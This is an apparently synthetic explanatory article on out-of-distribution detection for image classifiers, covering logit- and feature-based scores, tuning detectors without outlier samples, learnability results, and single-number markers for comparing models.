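# Out-of-distribution scores computed without outlier samples, and their use as single-number markers for comparing models

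## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and the two uses of a score

An out-of-distribution score estimates how typical a single input is of a trained classifier's training data. Engineers use such scores to catch inputs on which any prediction would be worthless. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a program that recognises dishes. Many scores need only the classifier and data like its training data. More recently, researchers have used the same quantities to compute a single number for a whole model, hoping to predict how well the model performs on data unlike its training data. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

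### From an image to a label

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it first passes the pixel values through a stack of layers, which end in a vector of activations, often several hundred numbers long. These are the penultimate features, so called because only one layer comes after them. That last layer is linear. For each class it takes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant, and the result is one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

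$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for the input $x$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and people commonly read that class's softmax probability as the network's confidence. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Increasing the top logit from 5 to 6 raises the first class's probability to 0.976.

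### Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A softmax classifier divides all its probability among the known classes and leaves none for "none of these". If a network trained on cats and dogs is given a photograph of an airplane, its two probabilities still sum to one, and it may favor one class over the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a network only needs to learn the features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may have some of those features. They also trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped the cats', since the training task didn't require telling the two apart. A standard score based on distances between features ranked an image from the training classes as more typical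 than a dog in only 53.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The exponential in the softmax formula worsens overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs by turning small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence was 91%.

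*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, gives arbitrarily high confidence to almost any input that is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the largest softmax probability tends to 1. The proof covers almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

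Hein and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't be scaled without limit. They also show that a classifier whose outputs fade with distance from the training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. So the overconfidence comes from how common networks extrapolate and is not inherent to classification. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still show a long tail of overconfident predictions on inputs clearly unlike their training data.

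Confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In the experiment with noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the network's average confidence on noise images was 91%, yet a real digit received higher confidence than a noise image in about 90% of pairs. Detection scores depend on this ordering, so a badly calibrated network can support a decent detector.

### New classes and changed conditions

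In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. OOD data can differ from the training data in two ways, which call for opposite responses. In semantic shift, the classes are new. A CIFAR-10 network given a picture of an apple should reject it, because every answer the network can give is wrong. In covariate shift, only the conditions have changed, so the network should still classify a blurred photograph of a dog correctly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system that encounters a bicycle, a category outside its training, with one that has to work at night, when the categories may be familiar but its performance is likely to drop.

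New-class images also differ in how far they lie from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests detection methods under common rules. It treats the apples and bottles of CIFAR-100 as near outliers for a network trained on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has 100 other classes but its pictures have the same general look. Handwritten digits are far outliers because their classes are new and they look nothing like colour photographs. Far outliers tend to combine new classes with changed conditions, as *COOkeD* (2025) notes, and this makes them easier to detect.

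The grouping is less clean for ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. Its classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort outliers by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did on each dataset. "Near" therefore partly means "hard to detect" on ImageNet, and a lower detection rate on near outliers is expected.

Researchers disagree on whether a blurred image of a dog counts as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier work either left such images out of the tests or treated them as OOD. The OpenOOD benchmark treats them as ID because a blurred dog is still a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) shows that the right treatment depends on the detector's purpose. A detector meant to find new classes should accept every blurred dog, while one meant to prevent mistakes should accept only those that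 the network classifies correctly. The broad sense of OOD, any data from a different source, covers all these cases, provided the writer states each time whether the classes are new or only the conditions have changed.

### Detecting and generalizing

OOD detection means telling ID inputs from OOD inputs. Usually, an engineer picks a scoring function $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$, accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. Some papers reverse the sign, so that high scores mean OOD. OOD generalization means performing well on OOD data. It is easy to measure when only the conditions have changed, because the original network can be run on the altered images and its correct answers counted. New classes require another step, because the network has no output for a new class such as "apple".

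In a linear probe, researchers freeze the trained network, use it only to turn images into penultimate features, and train a new linear classifier on those features to recognise the new classes. The probe's accuracy on held-out images indicates how useful the features are for the new task. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026), the central recent study of single-number measures for whole models, reports a probe accuracy of 89.7% on 102 kinds of flower for one network pretrained on ImageNet. Guessing would give about 1%.

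The two abilities are easy to confuse, partly because papers use the terms differently. Chou and colleagues write that detection methods typically deal with shifts that leave the labels unchanged, and they contrast this with generalization to new classes. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and Yang and colleagues' survey use the terms in the opposite way, with new classes as the main thing to detect. The usage in these two papers is the better guide to the detection literature.

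A system that keeps learning after deployment would need both to notice that a concept is new and to have features good enough to learn it from. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found a trade-off between these abilities, which they link to neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's features towards a single point late in training. Tight clusters leave room around them in which unfamiliar inputs stand out, but they also lose variation within each class that a probe could have used to tell new classes apart.

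### How researchers measure success

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 of every 100 inputs are ID, a detector that never rejects anything is right 99% of the time. The usual replacement is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose three ID images, treated as positives, score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation.

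The AUROC averages over thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, measures performance at a single threshold. With ID inputs as the positive class, the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, and the FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. Papers differ on which class is positive. Harun and colleagues choose the ID inputs, and Zhang and colleagues choose the OOD inputs. Swapping the two and flipping the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it changes what the FPR95 measures. With OOD inputs as positives, the FPR95 is the percentage of ID inputs that the detector rejects while catching 95% of the OOD inputs. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

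Judging a number that describes a whole model requires a different tool, the Pearson correlation $r$, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Harun and colleagues report $r = 0.77$ between the degree of neural collapse and detection performance, and $r = -0.60$ between collapse and probe performance on new classes. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, here 59% and 36%. Both correlations compare the layers of a single network, so they do not show whether, among separately trained networks, the more collapsed ones detect better and transfer worse.

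### A score for an input, a marker for a model

A score is computed for one input to a fixed network, and it is useful if ID images tend to rank above OOD images. Chou and colleagues define a marker as a function $m(\theta, D_{\mathrm{ID}})$ that takes a network's parameters $\theta$ and an ID dataset $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and returns a single number indicative of how the model may fail on OOD data. For example, the largest softmax probability for one photograph is a score, and its average over all the ID test images is a marker. Ordinary test accuracy is also a marker. A marker is useful if it ranks models correctly, but a method that ranks images well may not rank models well, or vice versa.

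Computing out-of-distribution (OOD) scores from a classifier's softmax output goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. It used the maximum softmax probability to detect both misclassified inputs and inputs from a different distribution. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to the same year. Many alternative scores followed, some computed from the logits and some from internal features.

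Chou and colleagues presented work on markers at the same conference nine years later, using an analogy from medicine. Doctors used cholesterol as a warning sign of heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. Similarly, the researchers look for measurements of a network that forecast failure, and leave the internal mechanism for later. They also borrow the distinction between a diagnostic sign, which identifies an existing condition, and a prognostic one, which forecasts a future risk. Their markers are meant to be prognostic, since the OOD task is unknown when someone computes them.

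The practical motive is to help users choose between models. Public repositories often offer several sets of trained weights for the same network design, and users tend to pick the one with the highest ID accuracy. Chou and colleagues trained many networks with similar ID accuracy and found that their performance on new classes could still differ widely, so users would benefit from a better guide than ID accuracy.

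Cholesterol became a useful warning sign because researchers compared people's levels with their later health. A marker for networks needs the same kind of evidence. It can be computed from ID data alone, but checking whether it predicts performance on OOD data requires testing many trained networks on such data. A correlation found in one study may not hold for other networks or shifts.

For a CIFAR-10 network, a marker might predict how well the network's features transfer to new classes, measured by a linear probe on CIFAR-100. It might predict how well the network supports outlier detection, measured by some score's AUROC in separating CIFAR-10 images from images of new classes. Or it might predict accuracy on the same classes under changed conditions, as in CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, altered brightness and other corruptions. One number is unlikely to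 predict all three equally well. If the opposite signs that Harun and colleagues found across layers also hold across networks, a marker that tracks neural collapse would predict better detection and worse transfer for the same model.

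## What it means to work without outlier samples

When building a detector, engineers may train the network on outliers, fit only the detector to them, or use them only to choose a setting. A method that uses no outliers may still need class labels for the ID data, or it may need no data at all. The table orders some well-known methods by what the engineer must have.

| Data the method uses | Example | What the data are for |
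|---|---|---|
| OOD samples, for fitting | Outlier Exposure | Training the network to spread its probability evenly on outliers |
| OOD samples, for tuning only | ReAct, as run in the OpenOOD benchmark | Choosing the level at which to cap large activations |
| Labelled ID data | Class-conditional Mahalanobis score | Locating the centre of each class's features |
| Unlabelled ID data | Global Mahalanobis score | Locating one centre for all the features |
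| No samples | Maximum softmax probability | Nothing, since the score needs only the network's output |

Fitting to outliers works best when the engineer knows what kind of outlier will appear. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) name choosing suitable outliers and the risk of overfitting to them as key difficulties for methods like Outlier Exposure.

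### Working with no data

*Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (Begon and Geurts, 2021) introduced the strictest setting, in which the user can inspect a network's parameters and activations but has no images to use for adjusting anything. Companies often release a network without its training data because the data are private, too large to distribute or commercially valuable, and sometimes the data are lost.

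Begon and Geurts found only two earlier methods that fit this setting, the maximum softmax probability and ODIN. ODIN slightly perturbs the input and flattens the softmax before taking its maximum. It qualifies only with its default perturbation size, which the original researchers chose through experiments on CIFAR. A method that requires no data from its user can therefore still depend on data that others used to develop it. Because ODIN's default came from CIFAR, Begon and Geurts expected it to do well in their own CIFAR tests.

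Begon and Geurts also built a score that uses no outlier samples, by adding up a dozen or so simple measurements of the network's activations. They put the measurements on a common scale using a mean and a spread for each, estimated from random noise images. For comparison, they fitted a linear classifier to half of the in-distribution test images and half of the outliers, then tested it on the remaining halves. With a CIFAR-10 network, the summed score reached an AUROC of 0.978 against photographs of house numbers, and the classifier reached 0.998. Against Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of everyday photographs, the figures were 0.889 and 0.908. The classifier had the advantage of being fitted to the same kind of outlier it was tested on, a situation that Begon and Geurts call ideal and unrealistic.

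Choosing a threshold is also hard without ID images. Begon and Geurts argue that nobody can choose one automatically without assuming something about the outliers, such as their share of the incoming images.

### Labels and outliers are separate requirements

A detector is label-free if fitting it requires no class labels for the ID data, whether or not it requires outliers. The class-conditional Mahalanobis score needs labels but no outliers. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, and finding those centres requires knowing the class of each training image. Begon and Geurts' linear classifier is label-free but needs outliers.

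*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studied detectors that need neither outlier samples nor labels. They fitted a global Mahalanobis score to unlabelled features from large pretrained networks. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as new classes, the score reached an AUROC of 0.970 on the largest of the study's three DINOv3 image models. "Label-free" here describes only how the detector is fitted. One of the other networks, a vision transformer, had been trained to classify ImageNet pictures, so labels had already shaped its features.

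### Outliers hidden in the settings

Most detectors have at least one setting to choose. For ReAct, it is the cap on activations. KNN, a nearest-neighbour detector, measures the distance from an input's features to the $K$-th closest training example, and its setting is $K$. PLF, a more flexible method that reshapes the features before scoring them, has seven. Researchers commonly choose the values that best separate ID images from a tuning set of outliers.

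The OpenOOD benchmark takes its tuning outliers from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet networks. Both collections also supply test outliers. The tuning and test images are different, but because they share a source, the detector has an advantage on those test sets that it would lack against unknown outliers. A marker built from a tuned score has the same problem, because outliers influenced its formula even if its final computation uses only ID data.

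In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD and found that the false-positive rates changed enough to alter the detectors' ranking. They then compared three ways of tuning without real outliers. One uses images of pure random noise, another uses training images with a tiny perturbation calculated to increase the network's error, and the third, their own proposal, holds out some of the training classes. The AUROCs below show how much the choice can change a single detector's performance.

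| Detector, ID data and test outliers | Tuned on noise | Tuned on perturbed images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLF, CIFAR-100, handwritten digits | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
| KNN, ImageNet, iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.638 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| ASH (one setting), CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.733 | 0.810 | 0.763 |
| KNN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |

Having few settings does not protect a detector from a bad tuning set. KNN has only one setting, yet its AUROC changes by more than 0.2 in one test, though it hardly changes in another.

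Mondal and colleagues pick some training classes at random, retrain the network on the rest and treat the held-out classes as outliers. They repeat this with different random choices, find the detector settings that work best on average across the retrained networks, and use those settings with the original network, which was trained on every class. Holding out too few classes gives a narrow picture of possible outliers, while holding out too many produces a network unlike the original, so they try several numbers and keep the one that scores best on freshly drawn samples. For CIFAR-10, they hold out between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number, which means training 50 extra networks. The method requires class labels but no outlier samples. Vyas and colleagues had already used the idea of leaving classes out in 2018, when they built a detector from an ensemble of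 "leave-out" classifiers.

The gains were largest for the detectors with the most settings. On the CIFAR benchmarks, held-out classes gave PLF the best of the three results on 10 of 12 test sets. On the ImageNet benchmarks, they gave the best result on 12 of 15 test sets for PLF but on none of the 15 for ASH. According to the paper's text, PLF did best with held-out classes on all five test sets for an ImageNet ResNet-50, a standard network design, but the paper's table shows this for only three. For PLF on a 200-class version of ImageNet, the rule for choosing how many classes to hold out selected 10, which gave the lowest average AUROC of the four options, 0.871 against 0.880 for the best.

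Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with OpenOOD's tuning on real outliers and concluded that it loses little performance. Their results support this for near outliers, where tuning on held-out classes matched or slightly beat OpenOOD's tuning in eight of ten comparisons across five detectors and two ImageNet benchmarks. On far outliers it did worse in all ten, by between 0.003 and 0.034. The largest loss exceeds the gap between ReAct and ASH on the same benchmark, so it could easily change which detector looks best. This pattern makes sense because a class held out of ImageNet looks like the rest of ImageNet and so resembles a near outlier. OpenOOD's advantage may also come partly from tuning on outliers from the same source as OpenImage-O, one of the three far test sets.

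### Outliers made from ID data

Retraining dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so other researchers make pseudo-outliers, artificial examples that stand in for real outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) uses them for ATLI, a score that combines the largest logit with a selection of lower-ranked ones. Half of the pseudo-outliers are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are feature vectors, which the researchers draw from the low-probability region of a single bell-shaped distribution fitted to all the training features. They reason that blends stay within the range of the training data, so the feature vectors are needed to cover the space outside it. ATLI then keeps the logit ranks that best separate training images from pseudo-outliers.

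LogitGap, a score proposed by Liang and colleagues, compares the largest logit with the next few, and the user must choose how many to include. Liang and colleagues assume access to at most 100 ID images. They create artificial outliers by interpolating between the features of these images and adding random noise, then choose the number of logits for which the outliers differ most from the ID images.

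Each recipe relies on a guess about where real outliers will lie. A blend of a cat and a truck belongs to no class, but it is made entirely of familiar parts. The perturbed images in Mondal and colleagues' comparison still show the original objects, so they represent changed conditions more than new classes. Noise images are so different from photographs that training a detector to tell them apart may do little to help it with images of apples and bottles. Mondal and colleagues found that neither noise nor perturbed images worked consistently better, and some of the poor results in their table come from noise.

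Using pseudo-outliers also does not prevent real outliers from influencing a score's design. Liang and colleagues started from the observation that ID images tend to have one dominant logit while outliers have flatter logits, which they illustrate with iNaturalist photographs as the outliers. Shijo and colleagues used the same collection to show that lower-ranked logits can be informative. Some exposure to real outliers is unavoidable, because researchers have to try an idea on outliers to know whether it works. This exposure helps less than tuning on the test source, but a fair test should still include outliers that were not used in the design.

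### Two borderline cases

Barkley and colleagues' second detector, ReSCOPED, fits a small diffusion model to unlabelled features. They set its noise level to about 0.09 after testing how well the detector separated SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and then used that value everywhere. Anyone applying ReSCOPED to a new task therefore needs no outlier samples, although its designers did use outliers once to tune it.

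Using outliers to choose the noise level probably had little effect on Barkley and colleagues' results. The SVHN and CelebA pair reappears in their fullest comparison, where ReSCOPED scores at least 0.999 on every network, but the global Mahalanobis score, which has no noise level, scores 1.000 on the same pair. Performance also stayed near its peak over a broad range of noise levels across 59 combinations of network and task. They needed outliers to find that range, however, so it supports reusing their noise level, but their original choice still depended on outliers.

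Another difficulty is that a pretrained network may already have learned from the classes treated as new. When researchers train a network on CIFAR-10 alone, the apples in CIFAR-100 are new to both the network and the detector. DINOv3, however, learned from a vast collection of images that very likely included apples. The method still counts as outlier-free, because researchers fit the detector without apples and don't label them as outliers. But "new class" now means new to the data used to fit the detector, so a high AUROC is weak evidence of how the network would treat something truly unfamiliar. In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score rises from 0.864 on the smallest of three DINOv3 models to 0.970 on the largest. All three learned from the same collection, so exposure to the classes can't by itself explain the improvement, though it may explain why all three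 do so well. Mondal and colleagues avoid this problem by retraining their networks without the held-out classes.

### Why every score assumes something about outliers

Suppose ID inputs follow a probability density $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ and outliers follow another, $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$. Among all detectors that accept a given share of ID inputs, the one that lets through the fewest outliers accepts the inputs with the largest likelihood ratio:

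$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}$$

Begon and Geurts start from the same ratio turned upside down and note that the outlier density is unknown in advance. The argument that an ID-only score must assume something about outliers then runs as follows:

1. The best possible ranking of inputs depends on both densities.
2. ID data can reveal the numerator but carry no information about the denominator.
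3. Different outlier densities generally lead to different best rankings.
4. Any score chosen without outliers is therefore the best choice for some kinds of outlier and a worse one for others.

Ranking inputs by $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ alone still makes an assumption about outliers. It treats $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ as constant, which means that outliers are spread evenly over the space. This assumption depends on which space is used, because a density that is even over pixel values is generally uneven over penultimate features.

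A one-dimensional example shows how ranking by density can fail. If ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ranking by density favours inputs near 0. If the outliers follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3, the best rule is to prefer smaller numbers, so −4 should count as more typical than 0, the reverse of the density ranking. If the outliers have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, they cluster where the ID density is highest, and ranking by density gives an AUROC of about 0.30, well below chance.

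Something similar happens with images. Barkley and colleagues reproduce earlier results for a detector that ranks images by their likelihood under a diffusion model. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, its AUROC is 0.091, which means it ranks the outlier as more likely in about 91% of pairs. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC is 0.990. Imperfect density estimates may be part of the cause, but the same method succeeds or fails depending on which outliers it is tested on.

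The argument concerns the best possible detector, but a detector can be useful without being the best. A score beats chance if it ranks ID inputs above outliers more often than not, which is true for many kinds of outlier. On the largest DINOv3 model, the global Mahalanobis score reached at least 0.970 on all six pairings with CIFAR-10 or CelebA as ID data. It fell to 0.865 when the ID data were 200 ImageNet classes and the outliers came from SSB-hard, a set of similar-looking new classes. A score can work well under a mild assumption, but testing whether that assumption holds for a particular kind of outlier requires outlier samples.

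### What can be learned from ID data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm trained only on ID data could be guaranteed to detect many kinds of outliers. They used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training samples, very probably comes close to the best detector available, whichever of the permitted distributions it faces. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended this work by deriving a condition that any learnable case must satisfy and using it to prove that in several scenarios no algorithm can succeed.

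Without outlier samples, an algorithm cannot distinguish between two settings that have the same ID data but different outliers, so it must produce the same detector for both. If the two settings require different detectors, it must do badly in at least one of them, and collecting more ID data will not help. Ordinary classification avoids this problem because its training and test data come from the same distribution. Standard PAC results for classification hold for every distribution, but the extended article shows that no theory of OOD detection can be that general. Detection is learnable only under special conditions on the distributions and on the set of detectors from which the algorithm may choose.

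These results don't rule out working detectors, and Fang, Li and Liu note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. For example, if outliers never occur where ID inputs do, a detector that accepts exactly the ID region is right in both imaginary worlds. The detector must still learn the boundary of that region from ID data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of success. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is sufficient for every permitted case, while non-uniform learnability lets the required size vary from case to case. Under the weaker definition, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms with estimates of how much data they need. The positive results still require conditions, because no amount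 of ID data can distinguish two situations in which the ID data are identical.

A score computed from a network's features can separate ID inputs from outliers only if those features differ between the two. More training photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks would not have required Li and colleagues' network to distinguish dogs from cats.

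## Scores computed from logits

A network's logits carry less information than the features they are computed from. A CIFAR-10 network with 512 features has only ten logits, so many different feature vectors produce the same logits and therefore get the same logit score. But these scores take little extra computation, because the network computes its logits anyway and the simplest scores need nothing else.

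Two invented inputs to a three-class network show how the scores differ. Input A has logits (5.0, 1.0, 0.5), with one much larger than the others. Input B has logits (2.0, 2.1, 1.9), so the network gives all three classes similar probabilities. In the formulas below, $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_K$ are an input's logits in descending order, and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the corresponding softmax probabilities.

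### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_1}$ gives the largest softmax probability as

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{-(z_1-z_j)}}$$

The score is 0.971 for A and 0.367 for B. It depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others, so it ignores the overall level of the logits. It also flattens out near 1. Doubling all of A's logits doubles every gap but raises the score only from 0.971 to 0.9995, so confident inputs get similar scores and are hard to rank against one another.

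Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy, $H$, runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. A's entropy is 0.149 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and B's is 1.095, just below the three-class maximum of 1.099. Low entropy suggests a typical input, so a detector uses $-H$ as the score. Unlike the maximum probability, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the top class has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when a single rival has the other half and 4.15 when that half is spread evenly over 999 classes. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the entropy nor the maximum probability.

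### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit score is the largest logit, $z_1$, which is 5.0 for A and 2.1 for B. It ignores all the other logits. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces the idea to ODIN, the detector that flattens the softmax. Later researchers concluded that ODIN works mainly because the flattening brings the softmax score closer to the logits, and tried using the logits directly.

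The energy score uses every logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define an input's energy as the negative of the log-sum-exp of its logits. Low energy means typical, so the detector uses the log-sum-exp itself:

$$\mathrm{LSE}(x) = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

This gives 5.03 for A and 3.10 for B. The log-sum-exp always lies between $z_1$ and $z_1 + \ln K$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula links the three scores:

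$$\ln p_1 = z_1 - \mathrm{LSE}(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{LSE}(x) = z_1 - \ln p_1$$

Energy equals the maximum logit plus $-\ln p_1$, which grows as the prediction becomes less certain. This term adds 0.03 for A and 1.00 for B. Three equal logits of 5.0 would score 6.10, above A, even though the three classes would be equally probable.

Shijo and colleagues rearrange the formulas in a similar way. The softmax score subtracts a term that depends on the other logits, the energy score adds one, and the maximum logit has no such term. They tested the three scores on several networks with ImageNet as ID data and averaged the results over six outlier collections. The table gives the FPR95 in percent. ID images are the positive class here and in the rest of the section.

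| Network | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 |

Each score wins on one network, so whether the lower logits should count for or against an input depends on the network.

Results on CIFAR-10 conflict in the same way. Using a WideResNet, Liu and colleagues found that energy had a lower average FPR95 than softmax over six outlier sets (33.0% against 51.0%), though its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.919 against 0.909). Liang and colleagues later used a ResNet-50 and a different group of six sets, and energy had a higher average FPR95 than softmax (48.3% against 37.2%). The choice of outliers can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested house numbers. On those, the FPR95 was 35.6% for energy and 48.5% for softmax in the earlier study,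 and 35.2% for energy and 25.8% for softmax in the later one.

Adding the same number to every logit of B shows which scores depend on the overall level of the logits. The last row is LogitGap, a newer score that is the average gap between the top logit and each of the others.

| Score | A | B | B with 3 added to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.971 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Entropy (low is typical) | 0.149 | 1.095 | 1.095 |
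| Maximum logit | 5.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Log-sum-exp | 5.03 | 3.10 | 6.10 |
| LogitGap | 4.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The shift leaves the network's prediction and its confidence unchanged, yet it moves B above A on the maximum logit and on energy.

### Does energy track the density of inputs?

Liu and colleagues claim that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, and that softmax confidence is not. The argument builds on *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which reads a classifier's logits as a joint density over inputs and labels. Writing $f_y(x)$ for the logit of class $y$, the steps are:

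1. Define the joint density as $p(x,y) = e^{f_y(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total equal 1.
2. Add over the classes to get the density of the input alone, $p(x) = \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}/Z$.
3. Take logarithms, which gives $\ln p(x) = \mathrm{LSE}(x) - \ln Z$.

Because $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by log-sum-exp is the same as ranking them by $p(x)$. The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) shows that the log of the softmax score equals the top logit minus $\ln p(x)$, up to a constant, so at a fixed top logit the score falls as $p(x)$ rises.

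The algebra is correct, but treating $p(x)$ as a density is an interpretation of the network, and the algebra doesn't connect it to how often inputs like $x$ occur. Liu and colleagues make that connection through training. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$ for the correct class $y$. A gradient step on the logits raises the correct one in proportion to $1 - p(y \mid x)$ and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. They conclude that training lowers the energy of ID inputs.

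There is something to this. If the correct class is already on top, such a step does raise the log-sum-exp, because the top logit dominates it. But the increases and decreases cancel exactly, so the loss never pushes the logits of an input up or down together. This is the main objection to the density claim. As *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes, any value $c(x)$ can be added to all the logits of $x$ without affecting the predicted probabilities. The cross-entropy stays the same too, while the log-sum-exp changes by $c(x)$. For any positive density $q(x)$ one cares to name, setting

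$$c(x) = \ln q(x) - \mathrm{LSE}(x)$$

produces a classifier with the same predictions and the same loss whose energy ranks inputs by $q$. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every image and rank all images in opposite orders by energy. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* treats this freedom as an opportunity and trains the network to model the inputs as well as the labels.

In real networks the last layer restricts the freedom. The logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $h(x)$ is the vector of penultimate features. Averaging over the classes gives the common level of the logits:

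$$\bar z(x) = \bar w \cdot h(x) + \bar b$$

Here $\bar w$ and $\bar b$ are the average weight vector and the average constant. If the features are held fixed, a shift $c(x)$ can only come from adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights and the same number $a$ to every constant, so $c(x) = v \cdot h(x) + a$. With 512 features, the shift therefore has 513 free parameters and can't be an arbitrary function of the image. A suitable $v$ could still reorder many inputs, and the earlier layers could in principle learn a feature that produces almost any shift.

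In ordinary training, the gradients of the loss with respect to the class weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean class weight vector $\bar w$ where it started, usually close to zero. The common penalty on large weights shrinks it further. Liang and colleagues' averages for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. From CIFAR-10 images to house numbers, the top logit drops from 9.02 to 5.51, while the mean of all ten logits, calculated from their figures, only rises from about 0.8 to 1.3. The mean logit is fairly stable in such a network, which helps explain why the energy score works. But this stability comes from the starting weights and the penalty, which are unrelated to how common an input is.

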